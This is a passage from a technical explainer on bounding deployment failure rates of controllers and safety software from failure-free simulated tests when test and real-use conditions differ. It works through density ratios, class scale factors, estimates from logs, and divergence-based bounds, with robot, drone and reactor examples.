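If σ_Q is smaller than σ_P, the last term wins far from the centre in both directions, so the ratio has a maximum. Setting the derivative to zero and substituting the solution gives

c = (σ_P/σ_Q) exp[(μ_P − μ_Q)² / (2(σ_P² − σ_Q²))].

With σ_P = 1 and σ_Q = 0.1, c is 10 when the means are equal, about 75 when they are 2 apart, and about 940 when they are 3 apart. It grows with the distance because a normal P produces few samples far from its mean. Broader sampling can therefore reduce c when P is centred away from Q. With the means 2 apart, raising σ_P from 1 to 2 lowers c from about 75 to about 33.

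For several parameters, Heinlein and colleagues derived a closed form that simplifies to

c = √(det Σ_P / det Σ_Q) exp[½ (μ_P − μ_Q)ᵀ (Σ_P − Σ_Q)⁻¹ (μ_P − μ_Q)].

Here μ_P and μ_Q are lists of means, and Σ_P and Σ_Q are covariance matrices, which record each parameter's variance and how the parameters vary together. The square root of a determinant is proportional to the volume of the ellipsoid that holds a given share of the probability, so the first factor is again a ratio of volumes. With five independent parameters, each ten times as spread out in simulation as in use, c is 100,000 if all the means agree. If every mean differs by two of the simulator's standard deviations, c is about 2.4 billion.

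The formula requires P to have the wider spread in every direction. If Q is wider, the ratio grows without limit in the tails, where P's density falls to zero faster than Q's. For example, with both means at 0, σ_P = 1 and σ_Q = 1.1, the ratio is 0.9 at the centre, about 8 at x = 5 and about 5,300 at x = 10. c is also infinite if the spreads are equal but the means differ. A useful bound may still exist in these cases, because so little probability lies that far out, but it has to come from another method.

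Hu and colleagues randomized the inertia and viscous friction of the joints by ±20%, which was more than wide enough for inertia but too narrow for friction in the leg motor they measured. The motor's inertia had a standard deviation of only 3% of its mean. If inertia follows a bell curve and the range is centred on the measured mean, c is about 5.5, ignoring a negligible tail outside the range. Viscous friction had a standard deviation of 39% of its mean, so a similar bell curve would put about 60% of its probability outside the range. Some of that spread may be measurement error, but the test gives no information about friction values beyond ±20%.

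### Correlated conditions

Multiplying one factor per parameter is correct only if the parameters are independent in use as well as in simulation. Suppose the robot's motors weaken as they heat up under heavy loads, so payload largely determines motor strength. The real pairs of payload and motor strength then lie in a thin diagonal strip across the square of sampled pairs. If motor strength stays within 5% of its range on either side of the diagonal, and the pairs are uniform in the strip, the strip covers 9.75% of the square and c is about 10. Checking each parameter separately would put c close to 1, because both still cover their full ranges.

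With normal distributions, correlation alone can make c infinite. Suppose P and Q give each of two parameters the same mean and standard deviation, but the parameters are correlated only under Q. Q then has the wider spread along the diagonal where both parameters rise together (or, if the correlation is negative, where one rises as the other falls), so the ratio has no maximum. If each standard deviation is instead half as large under Q as under P, c is finite, at 4 without correlation and about 28 with a correlation of 0.99.

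Designers can keep the ratio smaller by building known relationships between parameters into P. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) did this in *One Net to Rule Them All*, where they trained one network to race two quadcopters of different sizes. For each axis, each of the four propellers has a coefficient that describes how strongly it turns the drone. For two of the axes, they first drew a shared value between 200 and 800 and then drew each propeller's coefficient within 50 of it. If real drones follow this pattern and a simulator draws the four coefficients independently between 150 and 850, c is about 400 for each axis, or 160,000 for both. For the third axis, they gave all four propellers the same value. Independent draws would almost never produce four equal values, so the ratio for that axis would be infinite.

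Conversely, a relationship that is too strict can exclude the real drone from the distribution meant to cover it. The smaller drone's measured coefficients about one axis were 615, 598, 650 and 479. No shared value is within 50 of both 479 and 650, so the real drone lies outside the distribution and the ratio is infinite. This removes the guarantee, but the controller may still work. The network flew this drone around the track in every real test.

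The ratio c also depends on how the simulator enforces a relationship between parameters. A surface's dynamic friction, which acts on sliding objects, is normally no higher than its static friction. *Ada-BFM* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to interact with objects, therefore caps the sampled dynamic friction at the static value. Suppose both coefficients are drawn uniformly from the same range, and real pairs are uniform over the allowed half of the square. Capping moves every forbidden pair onto the boundary, where the two values are equal, but doesn't change the density in the allowed half, so c stays at 2. Discarding forbidden pairs and drawing again would reduce c to 1.

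### Conditions that change during a run

A friction value that stays fixed for a whole run contributes one factor to c. But the simulator may draw sensor noise afresh at every time step, and the condition then includes the whole sequence of draws. If the draws are independent, the density of a sequence is the product of the densities at each step, so a ratio bound of c₁ per step becomes c₁ᵀ over T steps.

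Suppose the simulator draws noise uniformly between −1.1 and 1.1 mm at each step, while the real sensor's noise is uniform between −1 and 1 mm. The simulated range is slightly conservative, and the ratio per step is 1.1. Over 100 steps, c is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, which raises the violation bound from 10⁻⁵ to about 14%, even if every other condition has the same distribution in simulation and in use. At 50 control steps a second, the rate in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), 100 steps last two seconds. Ferede and colleagues simulated races of 1,200 steps, and over that many steps a ratio of only 1.01 gives c ≈ 153,000. If the simulator instead drew a single offset for the whole run, with the same 10% error in its range, c would be 1.1.

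An engineer therefore needs to know when the simulator draws each quantity. *Ada-BFM* draws physical properties once, when the simulation is set up, and draws the depth camera's delay at the start of each episode. *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026), on robots that handle objects, keeps friction and mass fixed in each simulated environment but pushes the object repeatedly, with pauses of 0.75 to 2 seconds. The pushes reach 20 newtons late in training, and a ten-second run contains roughly 4 to 12 of them. If real pushes were uniformly distributed up to only 10 newtons, each push would multiply c by 2, so c would be between 16 and about 4,000.

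V reaches the full product only if it consists of runs in which the noise stays within the real sensor's limits at every step. A controller that fails only when the noise is mild would be strange, but the rule doesn't exclude it.

Knowing how long disturbances matter gives a much smaller factor. Suppose a violation at any given step depends only on the last k noise values and on conditions with the same distribution in simulation and in use. The probability of a violation at that step is then at most c₁ᵏ times larger in deployment, and in simulation it is at most P(V). Adding up the T steps gives

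Q(V) ≤ T c₁ᵏ P(V).

With T = 100, k = 5 and c₁ = 1.1, the factor is 161 instead of 13,800, and the bound is 0.16%. The assumption needs support from the controller's design and the machine's physics. A push can leave a robot off balance for many steps, and a network with internal memory, such as the one trained by Eschmann and colleagues, can carry the effect of an early disturbance through the whole flight.

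## Estimating the ratio from records of real use

The calculations so far assumed that the deployment distribution was known, for instance a friction window of a given width. An assessor usually has only a log, which is a finite list of the conditions in which the machine has been used. To compare the log with the tests, the assessor sorts conditions into classes. The tested share of a class is the fraction of simulated runs that fall in it, and the real share is the fraction of runs in use that fall in it. If the conditions inside each class occur in the same proportions in simulation and in use, the density ratio is constant within each class, and c is the largest ratio of real share to tested share.

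The mix of classes can change a test result even when the system stays the same. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so reweighting the accuracy for each class gives 90.7% there. But a test without failures gives no failure rate to reweight, so the bound has to allow for failures being concentrated in the class that would make them most frequent in use.

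### Reactor protection software

Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derived this bound for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when its temperature, pressure or neutron flux leaves the safe range. The software has to act only when an incident occurs, and engineers call each such incident a demand. The protection system at the British power station Sizewell B was tested on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of at most one failure per thousand demands. The international safety standard IEC 61508 permits the usual calculation only if the tests have the same distribution as real demands. Each type of incident should therefore be tested in proportion to its frequency, but the frequencies of rare incidents are uncertain.

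Suppose class i gets nᵢ of the N tests and the software passes them all. Let qᵢ be its unknown failure probability in that class. The probability of a clean result is the product of the terms (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ, and the assessor rules out any combination of failure probabilities that makes this product smaller than β. Because (1 − q)ⁿ is never more than e^(−nq), every remaining combination satisfies

n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … ≤ ln(1/β).

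If sᵢ is the real share of class i, the failure probability in use is s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + …. To find its largest possible value, treat ln(1/β) as a budget. Raising qᵢ costs nᵢ per unit and adds sᵢ per unit to the failure probability, so the worst case spends the whole budget on the class with the highest sᵢ/nᵢ. The result is

Q(V) ≤ S × ln(1/β)/N,

where S is the largest value of sᵢ divided by nᵢ/N. Bishop and Povyakalo call S the scale factor. It is the ratio bound c for classes, and ln(1/β)/N is the familiar ε for a test without failures. The formula is too pessimistic if the worst class has fewer than ln(1/β) tests, about three at 95% confidence, because spending the whole budget there would require a failure probability above 1.

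They also describe N/S as the number of "relevant" tests. Discarding completed tests until the rest have the same mix as real use keeps every test in the worst class, removes some from the other classes, and leaves N/S. If none of these remaining tests fails, they give the same bound as the formula. This matches the earlier result that about N/c of N broad samples count as draws from Q. Other researchers had already proposed discarding surplus tests but had not proved that the remaining tests support the bound.

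In the numerical example, the software passes 3,000 tests in five classes. If the real shares equal the tested shares, the 95% bound is about 0.001. The table shows the effect of raising the real share of one class by 0.1 and lowering the others by the same total.

| Class | Tests | Tested share | Scale factor after the rise | Bound by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 0.078 | 2.3 | 0.0023 |
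| 2 | 540 | 0.180 | 1.6 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 51 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 720 | 0.240 | 1.4 | 0.0014 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.500 | 1.2 | 0.0012 |

The same error of ten percentage points hardly matters for class 5 but multiplies the bound by 51 for class 3, which had only six tests. With so few tests, the exponential approximation is crude, and the exact bound is 0.040.

An average ratio would hide this problem. Bishop and Povyakalo criticize a formula by Ehrenberger that in effect averages sᵢ/nᵢ over real use and gives a bound far below 0.040 in this example. Only an assumption about where the faults are can justify using an average. Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002) assumes that every line of a program is equally likely to contain a fault. In one of that paper's examples, testing sends 99% of runs through one branch of a small program and 1% through the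 other, while real use splits evenly between them. The average scale factor is about 17, but a fault in the rarely tested branch would cause failures 50 times as often in use as in testing.

### Extra tests for rare classes

The remedy is to add tests in the classes where a small error in the real share would raise the bound most. If a class's share could be higher than expected by Δ, NΔ extra tests in that class keep the error from raising the bound. For Δ = 0.1 and N = 3,000, that means 300 tests. With 300 more tests in class 3, a rise of 0.1 in its real share leaves the bound at about 0.001. The worst case is then the same rise in class 1's share, which gives a bound of 0.0023. Adding 300 tests to every class would keep the bound at 0.001 whichever share rises, but takes 1,500 more tests.

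Bishop and Povyakalo also suggest a minimum number of tests per class. With 50 very rare classes and at least five tests in each, this adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 required for a target of one in a thousand at 99% confidence. The addition is small because it protects only against small errors. Five tests out of 4,600 cover a class whose real share is about 0.1%.

An assessor can plan a test knowing only an upper limit (the cap) on the share of real use that any one class makes up. Each class needs (cap/η) × ln(1/β) runs without a failure, where η is the target failure rate in deployment and 1 − β is the confidence level. With a cap of 20%, a target of one in a thousand and 95% confidence, that is about 600 runs per class.

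### An upper limit on c

If the real shares come from a log, chance affects them too. The assessor can allow for this as follows.

1. Define K classes before looking at the log, and record the tested share of each.
2. Divide the permitted error probability into two parts, β₁ for the log and β₂ for the tests.
3. For each class, calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the real share, with error probability β₁/K.
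4. Divide each limit by the tested share. The largest result is the upper limit on c.

Multiplying this limit by the violation bound ε, calculated with error probability β₂, gives a deployment bound with confidence 1 − β₁ − β₂. The error probabilities add because the deployment bound can be false only if a limit on some share or the test bound is wrong. Calculating each share's limit with error probability β₁/K keeps the total error probability for all the shares at or below β₁. Park, Dobriban and colleagues (2022) prove a guarantee of this kind for image classifiers in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*. They need limits on the shares in both distributions because they know both only from samples, whereas a simulator's operator can count the tested shares exactly.

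Suppose that, for the mobile robot with 300,000 clean runs, only friction and payload have a different distribution in use. The engineers divide each range into ten equal parts, which makes 100 classes with 3,000 runs each, or 1% of the total. Of the 2,000 independent trips in the log, 160 fall in the busiest class. That is 8%, so the observed ratio is 8. With β₁ = β₂ = 0.025, the upper limit on that class's real share is about 10.3%, and c is at most 10.3. The test bound at β₂ is 1.23 × 10⁻⁵, so the robot fails in at most about 1.3 runs in 10,000, with 95% confidence overall.

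A class that never appears in the log can determine c. Suppose the simulator had drawn one class, very slippery floors with heavy loads, in only 30 of the 300,000 runs, and the log contains no such trips. The upper limit on its real share would still be 0.41%, which is 41 times its tested share. To bring the ratio down to 10, the engineers would need about 6,000 more logged trips with none in this class. About 90 more clean simulated runs in this class would have the same effect, and these are usually much cheaper than trips.

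A Bayesian calculation can give lower figures. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) assesses a system of several language models and proposes an interval for each real share. If m of M logged demands fall in a class, the expected share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to prior opinion. With s = 2, the upper end for the unseen class is 0.1%, a quarter of the Clopper–Pearson limit. But the interval covers the averages that different priors lead to and has no stated probability of error, so an assessor can't combine it with β₂ in the same way as the Clopper–Pearson limit.

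Some recent methods do not account for uncertainty in Q. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates how many program runs are needed to certify a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, but it assumes that the distribution in use is known exactly and leaves estimation error to future work.

### Differences inside a class

The limit on c in the robot example depends on how the engineers drew the classes. A class's ratio of real to tested share is the average density ratio over the sampled conditions in that class, and the ratio can be much higher in part of the class. Suppose the trips in the busiest class all took place on floors with friction between 0.65 and 0.66, a tenth of the class's friction range. The ratio there would be ten times the class average, so c could be about 100 instead of 10. Merging classes can lower the estimate but never raise it. If a single class contains everything,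 both shares are 100% whatever the log contains, and c appears to be 1.

Classes still give a valid bound if the controller's failure probability in each class is the same in testing and in use. This is true when the failure probability doesn't vary inside a class, or when use within the class resembles the tests within it. Wiesbrock, who models the conditions that automated trains encounter, calls the first case the uniformity hypothesis. He recommends dividing classes until it is plausible, but admits that testers hardly ever have the resources to do this systematically. Bishop acknowledges the same weakness in the program example, where inputs that trigger a fault can become more common even though the faulty code runs no more often. A test without failures is little help in checking uniformity, because the observed failure rate is zero everywhere.

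Finer classes reduce this problem but make the log less informative. Dividing each of the robot's five parameters into ten parts gives 100,000 classes, with about three of the 300,000 runs in each. A log of 2,000 trips leaves at least 98,000 classes empty. The upper limit on an empty class's real share is 0.76%, while its tested share is 0.001%, so the empty classes alone raise the limit on c to about 760. The deployment bound is then at least 0.9%.

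The log also has to contain the information that defines the classes. Tunctürk and colleagues tested language models that read hazard statements from chemical safety pages, and grouped the substances by the number of statements in the correct answer. A log of requests would not show this number, so they suggest defining the classes by something visible in the input, such as molecular size, when estimating the shares from a log. They assumed the shares instead of estimating them.

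Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that missing detail can make a cautious analysis too optimistic. In their example, a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, fails once after a long clean record. They calculate the lowest confidence in the monitor that is compatible with the assessor's stated prior beliefs. Enough further clean operation restores the required 95% confidence if the log omits which kind of failure occurred, but if the log includes it, the lowest confidence under the same beliefs falls to zero and stays there however much clean operation follows. Leaving out the type of failure makes the monitor look better, just as merging classes makes c look smaller.

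They recommend recording the software version, the inputs and the operating conditions for each decision. As a precedent, they cite a field trial of connected vehicles in the United States that recorded vehicle data ten times a second along with video. Analysts later labelled the road layout, lighting and weather. An assessor can use raw records like these to define finer classes later, which is not possible with a log of summary labels.

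The number of entries can exaggerate how much information a log contains. A robot that crosses the same corridor 2,000 times provides closer to one independent measurement of friction than 2,000. Tunctürk and colleagues had this problem in their tests, where 267 usable runs covered only nine substances, so the effective sample size was somewhere between 9 and 267. The Clopper–Pearson limits are valid only if the entries are independent and come from a stable Q. If use changes over time, an old log may no longer describe current use. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) therefore combines testing with monitoring of the real shares, and considers adding tests when the shares change.

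### Why a log cannot limit an arbitrary density

Without further assumptions, an assessor cannot establish an upper limit on the maximum density ratio from a finite log, so estimating the ratio at every point is not a way to avoid using classes. Suppose one trip in 100,000 takes place on floors whose friction lies in an interval a billionth as wide as the sampled range. The density ratio in that interval reaches at least 10⁻⁵/10⁻⁹, or 10,000. A log of 2,000 trips has a 98% chance of containing none of these trips, in which case it looks like a log from a building without such floors. Making the interval ten times narrower raises the ratio tenfold and leaves that chance unchanged. So for any finite limit calculated from the log, some distribution of real trips has a higher maximum ratio and would probably have produced an indistinguishable log.

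Requiring the density to be continuous does not help, because a narrow peak can have smooth sides. *Local polynomial density ratio estimation* (2026) uses such peaks to prove that when a density is known only to be continuous, the worst-case error in estimating it even at a single point stays above a fixed amount however large the sample. These peaks matter less for Q(V) than for c. The one in the example can add at most one failure per 100,000 runs, so an assessor can set such a small part of Q aside and count it separately.

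A log can still provide a lower limit on c. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, obtains such limits by finding the smallest value a quantity takes among all distributions compatible with the data. In the robot's log, the busiest class has a real share of at least about 6% and a tested share of 1%, so c is at least about 6, however the trips are spread within the class. For two-sided limits, *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* cites Donoho's finding that an arbitrary curve usually has no useful confidence band, and concludes that the curve's smoothness or shape must be restricted.

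Park and colleagues assume that the densities are smooth, using a constant E to limit how much they can vary within a class, and add E to the upper limit on the real share. In the robot example, E = 0.001 raises the ratio for the busiest class only from 10.3 to 10.4, but raises the ratio for the class with 30 runs from 41 to 51. The smoothness assumption holds only if the classes are small enough, and the number of classes needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Park and colleagues therefore grouped the images in their experiments into ten classes by a rough estimate of the density ratio. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, point out that there is no theory for choosing E or the number of classes.

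Almeida and colleagues instead treated their estimated ratios as accurate and used the largest one as the upper bound. They tested this on a fraud detector that should wrongly flag at most 5% of legitimate transactions, calibrating it on two groups of clients and applying it to a third. When they ignored the change of clients, the error rate for one group was about twice the limit. When they used estimated ratios, the rate stayed within the limit for two groups and exceeded it by about a quarter of a percentage point for the other, probably because of errors in the ratios. Estimated ratios can therefore be a large improvement, but the largest estimate isn't an upper confidence limit on c.

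A common way to estimate ratios is to train a classifier to tell samples from P and Q apart and convert its probabilities into ratios. This works worst when the distributions are far apart, a problem known as the density chasm. Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* that even a weak classifier can then separate the samples, so good classification doesn't show that the ratios are right. A narrow operating window inside a broad sampled range can cause the same problem. They also prove that the average logarithm of a density ratio is hard to bound without assumptions. Even if both densities in the ratio are known exactly, a confidence interval based on samples from a third distribution must usually be wider the more those two densities differ.

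Assuming a parametric form is a stronger assumption, but it needs much less data. Suppose engineers measure friction at 50 independently chosen spots, get a standard deviation of 0.025, and assume that friction follows a bell curve well inside the sampled range of 0.2 to 1.2. The peak of the curve gives c ≈ 16. After allowing for error in the standard deviation, the engineers can say with 97.5% confidence that c is at most about 19. But a bell curve has only one peak, so if the building has a second kind of floor that the engineers did not measure, the calculation leaves it out.

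A cap on the density, or on the share of each class, can come from outside the log. For example, the warehouse might schedule at most 5% of trips over its loading ramp and enforce the schedule in software. This limits the ramp's share of real trips even if the robot has never worked there. The engineers still need to check that conditions on the ramp resemble those in the simulated ramp runs.

### The largest ratio the claim survives

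An assessor can report the tolerated ratio η/ε, the largest c at which the claim still holds, instead of estimating and defending a value of c. For the 300,000 clean runs and a target of one failure in a thousand, this ratio is 100. It depends only on the test and the target, and people who know the site can judge whether c could exceed it in real use.

The tolerated ratio sets a maximum real share for each class. A class with 1% of the tests can't exceed a ratio of 100, because its real share can't exceed 100%. The class with 30 runs has a tested share of 0.01%, so its real share may be at most 1%. The warehouse manager therefore has to judge whether more than one trip in a hundred could combine a very slippery floor with a heavy load. The log's upper limit of 0.41% suggests not. In the reactor example, a target of 0.01 allows a ratio of up to 10, so class 3 may make up at most 2% of real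 demands. A possible rise of ten percentage points would far exceed that limit.

The answers to these questions about classes still depend on what happens inside each class. A stricter check, which avoids this, is whether more than η of real use could fall in some region that contains at most ε of the sampled conditions. If not, no violation region allowed by the test can make the system miss the target. For the robot, the check fails if more than one real run in a thousand could fall in a region that holds at most a hundred-thousandth of the sampled range. It would fail if real conditions were uniform in a window one-fifth as wide as the sampled range for each of the five parameters, because a region of that size inside the window would hold about 3% of real runs. The two-parameter classes could not reveal this if the other three parameters also varied less in use than in simulation.

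Engineers can use a log to reject the claim as well as to support it. If the lower limit on c from the log is above η/ε, the broad test can't establish the target by this rule. The controller may still be safe, but the engineers need other evidence, such as where its failures occur or new tests with a better choice of P.

### Conditions missing from the simulator

If real use includes a class that the simulator never produces, that class's tested share is zero and no finite c exists. Adding more runs from the same simulator does not change this.

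A quantity that the simulator holds constant can have the same effect. If every simulated joint has zero static friction and every real joint has some, P and Q do not overlap at all. Leaving static friction out of the simulation made the six-legged robot of Hu and colleagues fall when it walked forwards. A fixed quantity does no harm if it can't affect failure, but simulated runs can't show this if they never vary it.

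The log can also miss the condition. If 2,000 independent trips include no wet floors, the real share of trips with wet floors could still be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence. If nobody records whether floors are wet, the log sets no upper limit on that share. An assessor should therefore include a class for conditions that match no simulated class, and ask maintenance staff and operators about conditions the sensors do not record.

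Once the engineers know about a missing condition, they can add it to the simulator and test the frozen controller again. They can also keep the robot from operating in that condition, for example by having it stop when a sensor detects water, if they test the sensor and count its misses. If neither is practical, they can treat every run under the missing condition as a failure and add to the bound an upper limit on the share of real runs that have that condition. For wet floors that would add 0.15%, which alone exceeds a target of one failure in a thousand (0.1%).

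## Bounds for when the density ratio has no finite maximum

When c is infinite, cε gives no bound. This happens when Q includes values outside the sampled range or has wider tails than P. The mobile robot's engineers might draw motor strength from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, while real motors follow one with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.055. A sharp enough peak in Q also makes c infinite. For example, the robot's sensor delay might rise and fall like a sine wave between 8 and 12 ms over the day. Because the delay changes most slowly near those two values, its density grows without limit there.

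The test can still be informative in such cases, because the conditions with very high ratios may make up only a tiny part of real use.

### Counting extreme conditions as failures

Choose a threshold t. Where r ≤ t, the usual argument applies with t in place of c, so violations there have a probability of at most tε under Q. Where r > t, assume that the controller always fails. Adding the two gives the truncated bound:

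Q(V) ≤ tε + Q(r > t).

Raising t increases tε and reduces Q(r > t), so the best threshold is an intermediate value. The inequality holds for every t whenever P(V) ≤ ε, so an engineer who knows Q can try many thresholds after the test and keep the lowest bound without changing β.

For the motors, the density ratio is 0.909 exp(0.0868 z²), where z is the distance from the mean in simulated standard deviations. The table shows the truncated bound, in failures per 100,000 runs, after 300,000 runs without a failure (ε = 10⁻⁵).

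| Threshold t | tε | Q(r > t) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 614 | 616 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.6 | 10.6 |
| 6.7 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |

The best bound is 8 failures per 100,000 runs, even though c is infinite. Any threshold t between 5 and 10 gives a bound below 11, so t need not be exact. If all five of the robot's parameters followed bell curves 10% wider in use than in simulation, the best threshold would be about 13 and the bound about 15 per 100,000.

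Conditions outside the sampled range have an infinite density ratio, so the truncated bound adds their full probability whatever the threshold. If the viscous friction that Hu and colleagues measured is modelled with a bell curve, the bound is therefore at least about 60%.

For the sine-wave delay, with simulated delays uniform between 0 and 20 ms, the best threshold is about 450 and the bound is 0.9%. If real delays were instead uniform between 8 and 12 ms, c would be 5 and the bound would be 0.005%. Real delays span the same 8 to 12 ms window in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the peaks in the sine-wave delay's density at the ends of that window.

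### The exact worst case

When P and Q are both known, the engineer can calculate the highest Q(V) consistent with the test result by adding conditions to V in descending order of density ratio until P(V) reaches ε. No other region with the same probability under P has a higher probability under Q.

*Parametric Scenario Optimization under Limited Data* (Lam and Li, 2019) derives this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Suppose a test has to decide whether a condition came from P or Q, and may wrongly choose Q with probability at most ε. By the lemma, the test most likely to recognize Q chooses it where the density ratio is highest. Plotting the highest Q(V) against ε gives the Neyman–Pearson curve. Its slope at ε = 0 is c, so the curve starts vertical when c is infinite, but its height at a positive ε can still be far below 1.

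The worst case equals ε times the average density ratio over the ε share of sampled conditions where the ratio is highest. This average is the conditional value at risk of the ratio, and it takes the place of c. Nemirovski and Shapiro use a formula that expresses conditional value at risk as a minimum over a threshold. Applied to the density ratio, it turns the worst case into the lowest value, over all t, of

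tε + Q(r > t) − tP(r > t).

This is the truncated bound with one term subtracted. The best truncated bound is at most twice the exact worst case. For the motors, the worst V contains those more than 4.4 simulated standard deviations from the mean. The robot then fails 5.9 times in 100,000 runs, compared with the truncated bound of 8. For the sine-wave delay, the worst case is 0.64%, compared with the truncated bound of 0.9%. V then consists of two intervals next to 8 and 12 ms, each a ten-thousandth of a millisecond wide. Few real controllers would fail only in those intervals, but ruling out that possibility requires information about the shape of V.

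Lam and Li calculated the curve for a Q whose mean is uncertain. Q is a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a mean anywhere between −1 and 1, and the violation bound is 5%. If P is the same bell curve centred on 0, c is infinite and the worst case is 26%. If P has twice the variance, c is about 2.33 and the worst case falls to 11.6%. If P is an equal mixture of bell curves centred on −1 and 1, c is 2 and the worst case is just under 10%. For the last two choices of P, the simple rule gives 11.7% and 10%, almost exactly the worst case. A modest change to P can therefore make an infinite c small. Lam and Li also prove that if the engineer knows Q exactly but knows nothing about V, the best choice for P is Q itself.

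A shifted mean has a larger relative effect when ε is smaller, because the failures can then all lie farther out in the tail, where the density ratio is higher. With equal spreads and means one standard deviation apart, the worst case is about 5 times ε when ε is 5%, and about 55 times ε when ε is 10⁻⁵.

### Bounds from average differences

Sometimes an engineer has only a single number that measures how much P and Q differ overall. Several such measures remain finite when c is infinite, and each gives its own bound.

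The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (r − 1)² over draws from P. Since r averages 1, the average of r² is 1 + χ². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the averages of the squares. Applied to r and an indicator that is 1 inside V and 0 outside, it gives

Q(V) ≤ √((1 + χ²) ε).

When P and Q are similar, applying the inequality to r − 1 instead of r gives a tighter upper bound, ε + √(χ²ε). For normal distributions, χ² is infinite if Q's standard deviation is at least √2 (about 1.41) times P's.

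Hölder's inequality extends the argument from squares to any power a above 1. The result has a short form in terms of the Rényi divergence of order a, written D_a, which is the logarithm of the average of rᵃ over draws from P, divided by a − 1:

Q(V) ≤ (exp(D_a) ε)^(1 − 1/a).

With a = 2, this is the chi-squared bound. As a increases, exp(D_a) approaches c and the exponent approaches 1, so the formula approaches cε. An engineer can try several orders and keep the lowest bound. For the motors, D_a is finite up to an order of about 5.76, and the best order, about 5.55, gives a bound of 9.7 failures per 100,000 runs, close to the truncated bound of 8. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (2019), a paper on investment risk, recommends the Cressie–Read divergences for heavy-tailed distributions. These also average a power of r, so they lead to the same bounds.

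The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of ln r over draws from Q. The logarithm grows slowly, so KL can be finite when χ² is infinite, as it is for any two bell curves. The bound comes from the data-processing inequality, which states that grouping conditions into classes can't increase the divergence. With only two classes, violations and successes, this means

Q(V) ln(Q(V)/P(V)) + (1 − Q(V)) ln((1 − Q(V))/(1 − P(V))) ≤ KL.

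The terms that involve only Q(V) add up to at least −ln 2, and the term with 1 − P(V) is never negative. Dropping that term and using P(V) ≤ ε leaves

Q(V) ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/ε).

Total variation, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It follows directly that

Q(V) ≤ ε + TV.

Setting t = 1 in the exact worst-case formula, without searching for a better threshold, gives the same bound. If Q puts probability outside the sampled range, total variation stays finite, while χ², KL and every Rényi divergence of order above 1 are infinite.

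Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, prove a guarantee of this type for a program that stops a slow optimization solver early. The answers are within 0.1% of the best possible with 95% probability. If new problems come from a distribution within total variation distance ρ of the original, the probability is at least 95% minus ρ. A shift of 0.02 lowers this guarantee only to 93%, but it would raise the robot's failure bound from 0.001% to about 2%.

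### A narrow window and a wider bell curve

The table compares the bounds at ε = 10⁻⁵ for two cases. In the narrow window, each of the robot's five parameters is uniform over a fifth of its sampled range, so c = 3,125. In the motor example, Q's standard deviation is 10% larger than P's.

| Bound | Narrow window | Wider bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio, cε | 3.1% | none |
| Truncated, best t | 3.1% | 0.008% |
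| Chi-squared | 18% | 0.32% |
| Kullback–Leibler | 76% | 6.1% |
| Total variation | 99.97% | 4.6% |
| Exact worst case | 3.1% | 0.006% |

For a uniform window, 1 + χ² equals c, KL equals ln c and TV equals 1 − 1/c. The chi-squared bound is therefore √(cε). Total variation is close to 1 for any narrow window, and adding runs does not reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler bound falls only with the logarithm of ε, so halving it from 76% to 38% would require ε = 10⁻¹⁰, or about 30 billion clean runs.

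Some of the figures for the bell curve are high because the formulas are simplified. Using ε + √(χ²ε) lowers the chi-squared figure from 0.32% to 0.05%. The ln 2 term alone adds 6 percentage points to the Kullback–Leibler figure, and solving the full inequality numerically gives 0.22%. Both improved figures are still several times the truncated bound, which uses the actual distribution of the ratio.

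Bounds that use an average of the density ratio can be tighter than cε even when c is finite. Suppose the simulator draws sensor noise at each of 100 steps from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.1 mm, while the real sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 1 mm. As in the earlier example with uniform noise, c is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and cε is 14%. However, 1 + χ² is only 1.0154 per step and 4.6 over all 100 steps, so the chi-squared bound is 0.68%. The bound from the Rényi divergence of order 5.5 is 0.10%, close to the exact worst case of about 0.08%. These bounds are tighter because the ratio approaches 13,800 only when the noise is almost zero at every step, which rarely happens. With uniform noise, averaging doesn't help, because the ratio equals its maximum whenever the noise stays within the real sensor's limits.

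### Why the largest ratio does best at low risk

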